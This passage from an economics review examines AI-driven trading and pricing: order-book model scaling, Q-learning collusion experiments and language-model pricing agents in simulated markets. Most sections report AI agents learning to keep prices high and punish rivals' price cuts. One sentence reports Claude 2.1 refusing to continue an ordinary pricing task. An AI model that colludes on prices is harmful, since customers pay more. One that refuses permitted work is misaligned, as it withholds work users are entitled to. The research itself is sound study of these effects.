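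In November 2026, unnamed sources told the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan that suppliers were charging trading firms 25% to 30% more for AI servers than originally agreed, and sometimes 45% more. Al Bayan's *Sharp rise in AI server prices* lists Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading among the firms affected. One source said buyers kept accepting the increases because computing capacity had become strategically valuable to them.

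This spending shows that firms expect computing power to be profitable, but it doesn't show that they are right. Each firm may be buying it partly because its rivals are, as in the race for speed.

### Models trained on order books

An order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell an asset. Researchers have started to train models on the stream of orders and cancellations that change the book, much as developers train language models on text. Given a sequence of events, the model predicts the next one. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the event that happened.

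*TradeFM* (2026) compares models with about 125 million, 250 million and 500 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.18. On that trend, halving the loss would take about 47 times as much compute.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, trained models of five sizes, the largest with 1.27 billion parameters, on 31.9 billion order events from 800 Chinese shares. They fitted this formula to the loss:

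L = 5.37 + 1.60/N^0.38 + 1.00/D^0.31

N is the number of parameters in millions, and D is the amount of training data in billions of events. For the largest model and the full data, the three terms are about 5.37, 0.11 and 0.34, which add up to 5.82. A model ten times larger would reduce the loss by about 1%, and ten times as much data would reduce it by about 3%. The 5.37 would remain no matter how large the model and its data became. The formula in *TradeFM* has no such floor, so it predicts much larger gains from further growth. However, three model sizes are too few to show whether the trend would continue.

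*What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) uses simulated order books, for which the lowest achievable loss is known. Models with only about 100,000 parameters reached that minimum. Variety in the training data mattered much more than model size. A model trained on one set of market conditions, or regime, had a loss of 3.57 in new regimes, where the minimum was 1.34. Performance approached its best only after training on about 256 regimes. Larger models still helped on real data, possibly because real markets are more complicated than these simulations.

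None of these scaling results measures trading profit, though Shabashev (2026), in *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting*, comes closer. He trained a 300-million-parameter model on about two weeks of orders from two cryptocurrency exchanges. Enlarging it to 460 million parameters barely reduced the loss, from 2.309 to 2.294. Using data that ended 15 days closer to the test period reduced the loss by about 0.5, while using 3.9 times as much data reduced it by only about 0.16.

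The larger dataset nevertheless improved the model's price forecasts more than the fresher one did, though both improvements were small and each comparison used only one pair of models. Shabashev also had several versions of the model generate simulated orders, and the versions with lower loss did not consistently produce more realistic prices. A firm that chose its model by loss alone could therefore pick one that simulates prices less realistically.

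He then trained the model to forecast prices directly. Its forecasts of price changes over the next 200 milliseconds had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual changes, compared with 0.39 for a standard machine-learning method that used hand-picked features of the order book. For periods longer than a few seconds, simple methods did as well or better.

The price changes it predicted were smaller than the spread plus fees, so a trader who bought and sold on these forecasts alone would lose money. Shabashev suggests using the forecasts for market making, or for timing orders that an investor already plans to place. Even a small improvement could be useful to a market maker if it helps them withdraw a quote before the price moves.

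### Why general AI progress may not carry over

Even successful trading signals are weak. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, who said that the firm was right 50.75% of the time and that this was enough to make billions. If each bet wins or loses $1, that success rate earns an average of 1.5 cents per bet. A firm would need about 18,000 independent bets before its average gain was two standard deviations above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A high-frequency trader can make that many bets quickly, but a firm that makes one bet each trading day would need about 71 years.

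More computing power doesn't create more historical market data, and simulated data can make up for the shortage only if the simulation is realistic. Old data also become less useful as markets change, and Shabashev's results suggest that this can happen within weeks in cryptocurrency markets.

Competitors who find the same signal also reduce the profit from it by trading on it. In the earlier example, two speculators who knew that an asset was underpriced by 12 earned 32 in total. If five speculators know the same thing, each buys 2 units, the price rises by 10, and each earns only 4, or 20 in total. When all firms predict better, their combined profit therefore falls and the price becomes more informative. In the speed race, by contrast, the profit from each opportunity stayed the same however fast the competitors became.

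In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used data on ten American shares to simulate traders that divided money between a share and a safe asset, using reinforcement learning with neural networks. The traders learned broadly sensible strategies, but when many of them interacted, they earned less than fully informed, rational traders would have. As with Q-learners that set prices, each trader's experiments added noise to the data from which the others learned. Collusion does not explain the result, because the traders could not base their actions on past trades. Gufler and colleagues warn that tests on historical data can overstate profits, because historical prices do not respond to the new traders.

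Large models are also too slow for the fastest races. A model with 300 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 600 megabytes. Reading all of them within 10 microseconds would require moving 60 terabytes a second, more than the main memory of a single current graphics processor can deliver. Firms in the speed race have instead moved trading algorithms from software into specialised hardware. They could still use a large model to work out in advance how far the futures price must move before a quote is stale, and have a much simpler program react when the price moves that far.

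## Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Simple learning programs can end up charging high prices in a simulated market without being told to. Researchers disagree about whether this shows skill or poor learning. More compute and better methods may raise prices further if high prices take skill, but should bring them down if they come from mistakes.

### Two programs with fifteen prices

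The best-known evidence comes from Calvano and colleagues, who had two Q-learning programs compete in the test market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. The programs could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price (about 1.43) to slightly above the monopoly price (about 1.97). They had no access to the demand formula, and their tables started with the profits a firm would earn against a rival that priced at random.

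The experiment covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. In nearly all the sessions, the programs settled on stable strategies. This took about 400,000 periods when they explored little and several million when they explored most. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations, and it began to rise long before the programs settled.

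At the representative setting, where the average profit gain was 85%, both programs ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of sessions, most often 1.78 or 1.82. In another 37%, each program held a constant price but the two prices differed. In the remaining sessions, prices cycled, usually repeating every two periods.

Programs that never learned to compete could also produce high prices, so Calvano and colleagues tested cases in which collusion should be impossible. A program with no memory cannot respond to a price cut, and a program that gives little weight to future profit has little reason to avoid provoking a response. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the spacing of the permitted prices would explain. When the discount factor δ, which sets the weight on future profit, fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, of which the spacing could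 account for 12 percentage points. Contrary to theory, the gain rose slightly at even lower values of δ. The researchers attribute this to a side effect of δ on learning.

### What happened after a forced price cut

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues ran the forced-undercut test described earlier. After the one-period cut, both programs followed the strategies they had learned. Where both had been charging 1.78, the average prices one period after the cut were roughly as follows:

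| Forced price | Undercutter's next price | Rival's next price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.54 |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.54 |

The rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. The firm that made the cut then raised its price if the cut had been deep and lowered it further if the cut had been shallow, so both firms charged about the same. In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods.

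The small price cuts are the most informative. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both prices fell to about 1.55 before rising again. They should not have fallen that far if they were only drifting back to a resting point, so Calvano and colleagues interpret the fall as punishment for the cut.

The demand formula shows why the cut was unprofitable. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 0.322 a period. Cutting to 1.58 raises the undercutter's profit to 0.353 for one period, but in the next, both firms charge about 1.55 and each earns only about 0.254. The undercutter loses about twice as much in the second period as it gained in the first, and prices still have to recover. On average, the forced cut reduced the undercutter's discounted profit by 3% to 4%, and across all sessions more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

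The programs could have punished price cuts more harshly, since prices stayed above the competitive level during the punishment. They also never learned to punish a cut forever. This makes sense when both programs are experimenting, because a single random low price would otherwise have ended the high prices for good.

Prices stayed high under many changes to the market. With three firms, the profit gain was 64%, or about 75% when the programs explored for longer. With four firms, it was 56%. When one firm's costs were half the other's, it was 76%. Random swings in demand reduced it to between 70% and 80%, depending on their size. A firm that entered and left the market at random caused the largest disruption. The profit gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and undercutting was often profitable.

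Each program's strategy depended heavily on the partner it had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped immediately from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. A firm could therefore save much of the learning time by training its program in a simulation first, but it could not expect high prices right away.

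### How much of this is collusion

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that the experiments give no reason for alarm. They simplified the market by allowing only two prices, 1.473 and 1.925. A strategy then consists of only four choices, one for each combination of last period's prices, so there are 16 possible strategies and 256 possible pairs. This let them check whether each pair was an equilibrium.

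They found three equilibria. In one, both programs always charge the low price. In another, called grim trigger, both charge the high price until one undercuts, and then both switch permanently to the low price. In the third, called win-stay, lose-shift, each program charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price if they did not. After one undercut, both firms charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price, much as in the larger market. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found that the most successful Q-learners in a simple market used win-stay, lose-shift.

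Of 1,000 sessions, 41% ended in win-stay, lose-shift; 2.4% in grim trigger; and 3.6% with both programs always charging the low price. The other 53% ended with pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium, meaning at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good deal of the high pricing came from these pairs.

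Den Boer and colleagues also question the forced-undercut test. Suppose firm A charges the low price only after it has undercut firm B, and firm B charges the low price only after firm A has undercut it. If an experimenter forces A to undercut, both firms charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. A loses money, which looks like punishment. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could undercut every period and keep the extra profit. Forcing B to undercut as well would reveal this, but testing only A would not.

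The two-price market may exaggerate how badly the programs learn. With 15 prices, Calvano and colleagues found that both programs were playing a best reply to each other in about half of the sessions. They put the average loss from imperfect replies at 0.2% and concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little from a trained program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, as described earlier, found plans that raised profit by 17.5%. Part of the gap may arise because the two figures measure different things. The 0.2% seems to be the loss from one wrong move followed by the best possible play. With δ at 0.95, making a mistake of that size in every period would reduce profit by about 20 times as much, or 4%, which still leaves most of the difference unexplained.

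### Whether a firm would live to see the profit

Den Boer and colleagues' objection about time is harder to answer. With δ at 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total discounted profit. On average, the program sets its price at random in more than 164 of those first 165 periods. High prices that emerge after hundreds of thousands of periods therefore add almost nothing to the firm's discounted profit.

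Part of the problem is that a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 is an odd choice for short periods. A firm that discounted profit by 5% an hour would value tomorrow's profit at less than a third of today's. A δ closer to 1 is more realistic, but in the two-price market the share of collusive equilibria fell towards zero as δ approached 1. With 15 prices, the profit gain declined but stayed between 70% and 90%. Den Boer and colleagues attribute this high gain to the range of permitted prices. When they centred the range on the competitive price, the gain fell much further.

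The range of allowed prices also lifts profits above the competitive level before the programs have learned anything. Random choices from the 15 prices average 1.70 and earn each firm 0.280 a period, compared with 0.223 under competition. If the range instead started at cost and was centered on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 22% less than competition. When Calvano and colleagues extended their range down to just below cost, the profit gain after training remained above 60%. The range therefore inflates the result but does not seem to account for all of it.

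Den Boer and colleagues tried to speed up learning in the two-price market. Collusive equilibria do not exist there while the programs still set prices at random too often. Win-stay, lose-shift became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 periods, when the chance of a random price had fallen to 29%. Making random pricing fade ten times faster cut this to about 1,230 periods, but the share of sessions ending in a collusive equilibrium fell from just under half to 16%. When random pricing faded a hundred times faster, the share fell to 1%. Faster hardware would not help, because the delay comes from how the method uses its experience.

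The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* adds that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and prices, and start it at the same moment. Yet the first alternative pricing rule tested performed better. The paper suggests that this much coordination would require an explicit cartel agreement. This is a good reason to doubt that firms would arrive by accident at the exact situation Calvano and colleagues simulated, although firms that buy software from the same supplier might come closer to it.

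### Learning from prices a program did not charge

A Q-learner normally learns only about the price it charged. *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2021) compared this "asynchronous" learning with "synchronous" learning, in which the program also calculates what every other price would have earned. When the programs gave no weight to future profit, synchronous learning led to competitive prices, while asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level.

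The two-price market helps explain the difference. If both firms charge the high price, each earns 0.338. If both charge the low price, each earns 0.223. A firm that undercuts alone earns 0.368, and its rival earns 0.118. Suppose two programs have no memory and ignore future profits. By chance, the last few times either tried the low price, the other did too. Each then estimates that the low price earns 0.223 and the high price 0.338, so both charge the high price. Their estimates for the low price never change because neither charges it again.

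A synchronous learner would calculate that the low price would have earned 0.368 against the rival's high price, and would switch. If both programs learn this way, both switch to the low price and stay there, because going back to the high price alone would earn only 0.118. Neither program could punish the other for cutting its price, so the high prices in the first case were a mistake.

The calculation takes hardly any computing power, but a firm needs to know its rival's price and how customers would have responded if the firm had charged a different price. Partial knowledge may be enough, though. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker and colleagues report that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous programs changed their prices significantly.

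Calvano and his co-authors replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the asynchronous programs in these experiments explored mechanically instead of at random. One mechanical method is to start the table with unrealistically high values, so that each price the program tries earns less than the table predicted, and the program moves on to the next. Calvano's team maintains that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

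The example supports part of this reply, because a program that sometimes tried the low price at random would eventually do so while its rival charged the high price, earn 0.368 and correct its estimate. The reply also casts doubt on one of Calvano and colleagues' own results. When they started the tables with high values and switched off random exploration, the programs colluded almost perfectly, but some of that collusion may have been spurious.

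### More exploration and better learners

In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) varied how thoroughly Q-learning programs explored. They found that programs that had seemed to collude priced more competitively when they explored more, and concluded that greater sophistication might increase competition. In an earlier study of simulated battery operators, Abada and Lambin (2020) also traced high profits to imperfect exploration. They found that a regulator could improve market outcomes by intervening while the programs were learning.

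These results seem to contradict those of Calvano and colleagues, whose three-firm markets became more profitable with more exploration, and those of den Boer and colleagues, who found more collusive equilibria when exploration faded slowly. The difference may arise because exploration has two opposing effects. It corrects mistaken estimates, which lowers prices, as in the two-price example. It also gives a program with memory more chances to learn how its rival responds to a price cut, which can sustain high prices. The net effect would then depend on the program's memory and how it explores.

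Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, generally learns in fewer periods, but it has not consistently raised or lowered prices. The review *Algorithmic collusion* reports that in Hettich's experiment, the neural-network version of Q-learning learned faster than the table version but ended with slightly lower profits. Of the fast learners that Frick tested, soft actor-critic reached a profit gain of only 30%, while proximal policy optimisation reached more than 80%.

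*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reviews experiments by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) in which the strength and form of high pricing depended on the type of algorithm and the market. It also describes work by Friedrich and colleagues in which neural-network learners cut their prices after a rival did, then raised them again together. At least some deep learners therefore learn responses that resemble punishment.

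Faster learning weakens the objection that pricing algorithms take too long to learn to keep prices high. Proximal policy optimisation needed 5,000 periods, which at one price change an hour would take about seven months, compared with about a century for a Q-learner. But the program using proximal policy optimisation priced high whatever its rival did, so a competitor could undercut it without provoking a response. High prices of this kind should last only until one firm finds a better strategy.

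None of these comparisons isolates compute. The learners differ in design as well as in how much calculation they do, and the experiments count pricing periods instead of processor time. Frick notes that reinforcement learning still performs worse on control problems than methods that use a model of their environment, especially when that environment keeps changing. Firms with better methods may therefore set prices without reinforcement learning. Language-model agents, for example, can set prices without first training in the market.

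### Prices at German petrol stations

The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Trade publications reported that algorithmic pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station priced as signs of adoption. These included changes in how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. Most of them happened around the time the software spread.

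A station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its profits, such as a new competitor nearby, so simply comparing stations with and without it could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by the station, reasoning that a national decision depends less on conditions at any one site.

Assad and her co-authors found that adopting pricing algorithms raised fuel stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its cost to the station. In the working-paper version of their study, margins rose by 9% on average, and only stations with local competitors saw an increase. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted an algorithm, but rose by 28% when both did. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add a little over 2 cents.

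The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The result for two-station markets also fits poorly with Brown and MacKay's model, in which one faster firm is enough to raise prices.

The study cannot show which kind of algorithm the stations used. As Assad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. Several kinds of software could have produced the prices in the data. Two programs might have learned to punish undercutting, followed fixed rules that matched each other's prices, or made similar errors in estimating demand. A researcher with access to the software could force a price cut and watch the response, as in the simulations. From prices alone,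 it is hard to tell whether a station that cut its price was testing its rival, responding to a change in local demand or following a rule.

Frick considers it an open question whether trial-and-error learning resembles what happened at these stations. Q-learners that started from scratch in the real market would probably have learned too slowly to explain the rise in margins. Software trained in a simulation beforehand, or following rules written by people, could have raised margins much sooner.

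## Language-model agents that set prices

Pricing agents built on language models can skip the long period of learning from the market that Q-learners need, because developers have already trained the models on large amounts of text. These agents have reached high prices in fewer than 300 rounds, which is less than two weeks at one price change an hour. They use far more computing power than Q-learners to set each price.

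A seller instructs a language model in ordinary words, so researchers can change a single sentence of the instructions and see how prices change. The model can also write an explanation for each price, which is useful but may not reflect what produced the price.

The evidence so far comes from simulated markets. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, but Keppo, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that such systems are too new to have produced much public data.

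### A test that most models failed

Fish and colleagues used the two-firm test market of Calvano and colleagues, in which the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Every round, each model receives its instructions, its cost, a ceiling on the price and up to 100 rounds of market history, including its rival's prices. The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the rival is also a program. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so it writes notes on its plans and insights, which the researchers include in the next round's prompt.

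Before introducing a rival, the researchers tested whether five models could find the monopoly price, the most profitable price for a single seller. Each model had three runs of 300 rounds. Only GPT-4 found the price, and it did so in all three runs. Llama 2 Chat 13B never produced a usable answer, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its runs. In a further test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them after each round.

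Only GPT-4 went on to the two-firm experiment, so the results do not show whether the weaker models would have charged more or less.

### What a change of wording did

GPT-4 agents competed in 21 runs of 300 rounds under each of two versions of the instructions. Both versions made long-run profit the top priority. The cautious version added "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The aggressive version instead encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned collusion or retaliation.

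Prices ended up above the competitive level under both the aggressive and the cautious instructions. Under the aggressive instructions, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 0.55. Prices were significantly higher under the cautious instructions, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to those of a cartel.

The model already had the information in the sentence about undercutting. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the cautious instructions whether a lower price would usually sell more, the agents answered yes all 20 times. The wording seems to have changed which considerations affected the model's prices.

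When the two firms used different versions, the aggressive agent charged less and earned more than its rival, although both still charged more than the competitive price. A seller might therefore choose the aggressive wording to beat a competitor, which would tend to lower prices.

The researchers also told aggressive agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, which should make a firm less worried about retaliation. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, a smaller effect than theory predicts, and the agents were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars in their notes. An instruction's effect on prices is hard to predict from its meaning.

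*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the main comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. The cautious instructions again led to higher prices, with 76% of those runs ending above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. Under the aggressive instructions, the average price was below the competitive level. The wording therefore affected prices in the same direction as before, but prices were no longer high under both versions.

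### Whether the agents avoid price wars

GPT-4's notes from the two-firm experiment contained 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents with the cautious instructions. This fits the idea that the agents kept prices high because they expected retaliation, but the sentences may not have influenced prices.

Fish and colleagues returned the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 restarts, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Erasing the notes might have changed prices by itself, but the researchers also erased them when they inserted sentences about undercutting, and the price then fell by 0.038. The inserted text must therefore account for at least part of the difference between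 the two results.

The effect is small, since the average price was more than 0.2 above the competitive level even under the aggressive instructions. But it covers only one round, so it could add up if the same concern influenced every price.

The researchers also measured how closely each agent followed its rival's last price. With the cautious instructions, a price cut of 0.10 by the rival was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next round. With the aggressive instructions, the response was only about 0.002. The researchers interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment. However, a firm that maximised only its current profit would also lower its price after a rival did, so following a cut is not enough to show punishment.

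### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment more directly. They ran the forced-undercut test in a copy of the market and compared the rival's next prices with those in the original. Both markets used the same random numbers, so any systematic difference came from the cut.

A rival's response is its own price cut as a share of the first firm's cut, so 1.00 means that the rival matched the cut in full. In the test market, a firm that maximised only its current profit would respond by 0.29 to 0.44. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that and makes the first firm's cut unprofitable.

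By this standard, only one of nine language-model agents given instructions but no training in the market punished price cuts. That agent, GPT-5.2, matched the cuts almost exactly when it used the set-up of Fish and colleagues. In the same set-up, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, responded by only 0.23. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars did not start any.

This weakens the case that language models generally collude in the strict sense. An agent may keep its price high because it expects retaliation, even though its rival would not retaliate. Customers still pay more, but a seller that tried undercutting its rival would find it safe.

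### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 and the cautious instructions, again in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79. The profit gain was about 0.43, whereas GPT-4 had come close to cartel profits. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every round, the profit gain would have been about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between firms. Tran and Yu saw similar variation with GPT-5.2. Only two of their eight sessions looked like a cartel, and the average profit gain was 0.27, even though the average price was above the monopoly level.

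The consultancy Keystone found no sustained collusion between two sellers that used GPT-4o or o3-mini, and prices settled at the competitive level. Keystone names newer models and longer runs as the main differences from the original experiment. Newer models alone cannot explain the result, because GPT-5.2 is newer still and often set higher prices. Longer runs might explain it, since collusion that lasts 300 rounds could still break down later.

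### When the sellers' agents differ

Keppo and colleagues tested one difference at a time in the same market. Their standard agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before it answers. They set its patience by stating a discount factor in the instructions, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for one that should consider only current profit. They ran each condition ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

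The table gives their average prices. The competitive prices for three or more sellers come from applying the demand formula to the larger markets.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 1.47 | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 1.47 | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 151 |
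| One 32-billion- and one 14-billion-parameter agent | 1.78 | 1.47 | 458 |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | Did not settle |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 1.31 | Did not settle |

Differences in patience and information both lowered prices, as theory predicts. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the threshold for the discount factor becomes

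δ ≥ (πD − πC)/[(πD − πC) + ρ(πC − πN)]

With the profits from the earlier example, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 0.8 if the rival notices only half of the cuts.

The agents did not follow the theory exactly. In one run the paper describes, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The impatient agent gave up some immediate profit, since charging about 1.55 would have maximized its current profit against that rival.

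The measured effect of adding sellers depends on the benchmark. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and find the five-seller price only 3% higher. It is about 15% above the five-seller benchmark of 1.31. With three sellers, the average price of 2.00 equals what a three-firm cartel would charge. The experiment supports the usual view that high prices are harder to sustain with many sellers, but the decline starts only with the fourth seller, and even five sellers did not fully compete.

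The difference in model size barely changed the final price, although the runs took more than twice as long. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. The experiment shows that models of different sizes can keep prices high together, but it does not show whether larger models charge more, because it did not include a market with two small models.

A check with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, gave the same main patterns. It also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

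### Markets with models from different companies

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets of four sellers using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its company's cheapest model, and Lee set reasoning to the lowest level available. Lee aimed to match the models as closely as possible in size and cost, not to compare strong models with weak ones, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still cost at least 12 times as much per token as GPT-5 nano. The study covered 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination.

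When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT-5 nano earned no more than they would have under competition, but customers did not benefit, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. A low profit gain can therefore come from prices that are too high as well as from competition.

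Mixing models did not reduce the profit gain on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, had larger profit gains than single-model markets of the same models. The gains were smaller in mixed markets that included Claude, which started with lower prices and cut them when rivals did. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less profitable than the average single-model market.

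Gemini raised prices but did not benefit most. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT-5 nano. Gemini's rivals charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price after only about one in five new undercuts.

Sellers in this market have a strong incentive to undercut each other. If three sellers charge the cartel price of 2.05 and the fourth charges 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each of the others' profits falls to 0.08. High prices lasted because the models rarely took full advantage of this, but an agent that searched harder for profit might.

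### How the model receives information and sets prices

Two sellers can use the same language model in different ways. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared several set-ups in a market with stronger price competition, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The competitive price is close to cost because a seller can win every customer by slightly undercutting its rivals.

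In one set-up, the model received the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices well above the competitive level. In another, the model received a summary of how profitable its own prices had been, and every 25 rounds it assigned a probability to each possible price. The software then picked prices at random according to those probabilities. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level, because each time a high price failed, the model shifted probability towards lower ones.

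The second set-up is much cheaper because it calls the model once every 25 rounds. If computing costs fall, more sellers could afford the set-up that kept prices high, which calls the model every round and shows it every price. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the frequency of calls may not explain the difference in prices.

When agents from different set-ups competed, one sometimes kept returning to a very high price while the other learned to charge a little less. Occasionally, the first briefly cut its price to win back customers. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them above cost. Keppo and colleagues' definition of convergence would not capture this kind of outcome.

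Language models also did well against older learning methods. Markets with only simple trial-and-error learners took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to become competitive, and a language model could make money in the meantime by undercutting the learners. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that calculate what every possible price would have earned. A seller that knows its demand well may therefore gain little from using a language model.

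### What reinforcement learning teaches about punishment

A firm can also train a language model further, using market profits as the reward. Tran and Yu did this mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model played sessions in groups of eight, and training made it more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the group's average. Before this training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would and did not react to its rival.

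What the model learned depended on its opponent. The table shows one training run against each opponent, followed by a test in which two copies of the trained model competed.

| Opponent in training | What the model learned | Profit gain of two copies | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Charge about 0.50 more than cost | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A rival that copies its last price | Keep the price high | 0.96 | 0.00 |
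| A rival that undercuts | Match price cuts | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The model that trained against itself learned to add a fixed mark-up of 0.50 to its cost, which was close to the competitive mark-up of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied the cost and all other money amounts by ten, the model still added about 0.50. It charged about 10.50, when the competitive price was 14.73.

The other two models earned the same profits for different reasons. The one trained against a price-copying rival learned that its own price cuts would later hurt it, but it never learned to punish a competitor's cuts, so a new competitor could undercut it and keep the gain. The one trained against an undercutter matched cuts, but only four of nine such training runs produced agents that punished reliably enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable. Even against those agents, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

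None of the models learned to start a price war, although a war would have deterred the undercutting rival and been worth its cost. They hardly ever tried one, so the training had nothing to reward. When the researchers forced price wars into the training, the models learned to use them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations much like the forced ones. Q-learners, which try every price at random, did discover price wars, but slowly.

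Earlier training therefore helps a language model learn faster but narrows the range of strategies it tries. More computing power spent on the same training might not help, because the model would keep making the same kinds of choices. The result comes from small models, and larger ones may try more varied strategies.

### When two sellers share a model that keeps learning

High prices could also result from how a developer updates a model. In *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse a market where two sellers take advice from the same model and the developer retrains it on the results. The model has some tendency to favour high prices, and its fidelity measures how closely its recommendations follow that tendency.

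A simplified example using the profits from the two-price market shows how this can go wrong. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.368 and the other 0.118. Suppose the model favours the high price half the time, and each recommendation follows the model's current preference with probability 0.9. The two sellers then receive the same recommendation 82% of the time.

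A seller earns 0.82 × 0.338 + 0.18 × 0.118 = 0.298 on average after a high recommendation, and 0.82 × 0.223 + 0.18 × 0.368 = 0.249 after a low one. Retraining on these results makes high recommendations more common. Yet either seller would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did. High recommendations look better only because both sellers usually receive the same recommendation. The mistake resembles that of the asynchronous learners in the previous section, and it requires no threat of punishment.

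If recommendations followed the preference only 70% of the time, the low price would earn more, 0.284 against 0.246, and retraining would push prices down. The low price would also earn more, 0.239 against 0.228, if recommendations followed the preference 90% of the time but the model started out favouring the high price only one time in ten.

Cao and Hu prove that below a critical level of fidelity, competition is the only long-run outcome. Above that level, both competitive and high prices are stable, and which one prevails depends on the model's initial tendency. With perfect fidelity, the model ends up recommending high prices unless it starts out certain that low prices are best. Sellers that configure a model to give consistent answers, which is normally a sensible choice, could therefore make high prices more likely.

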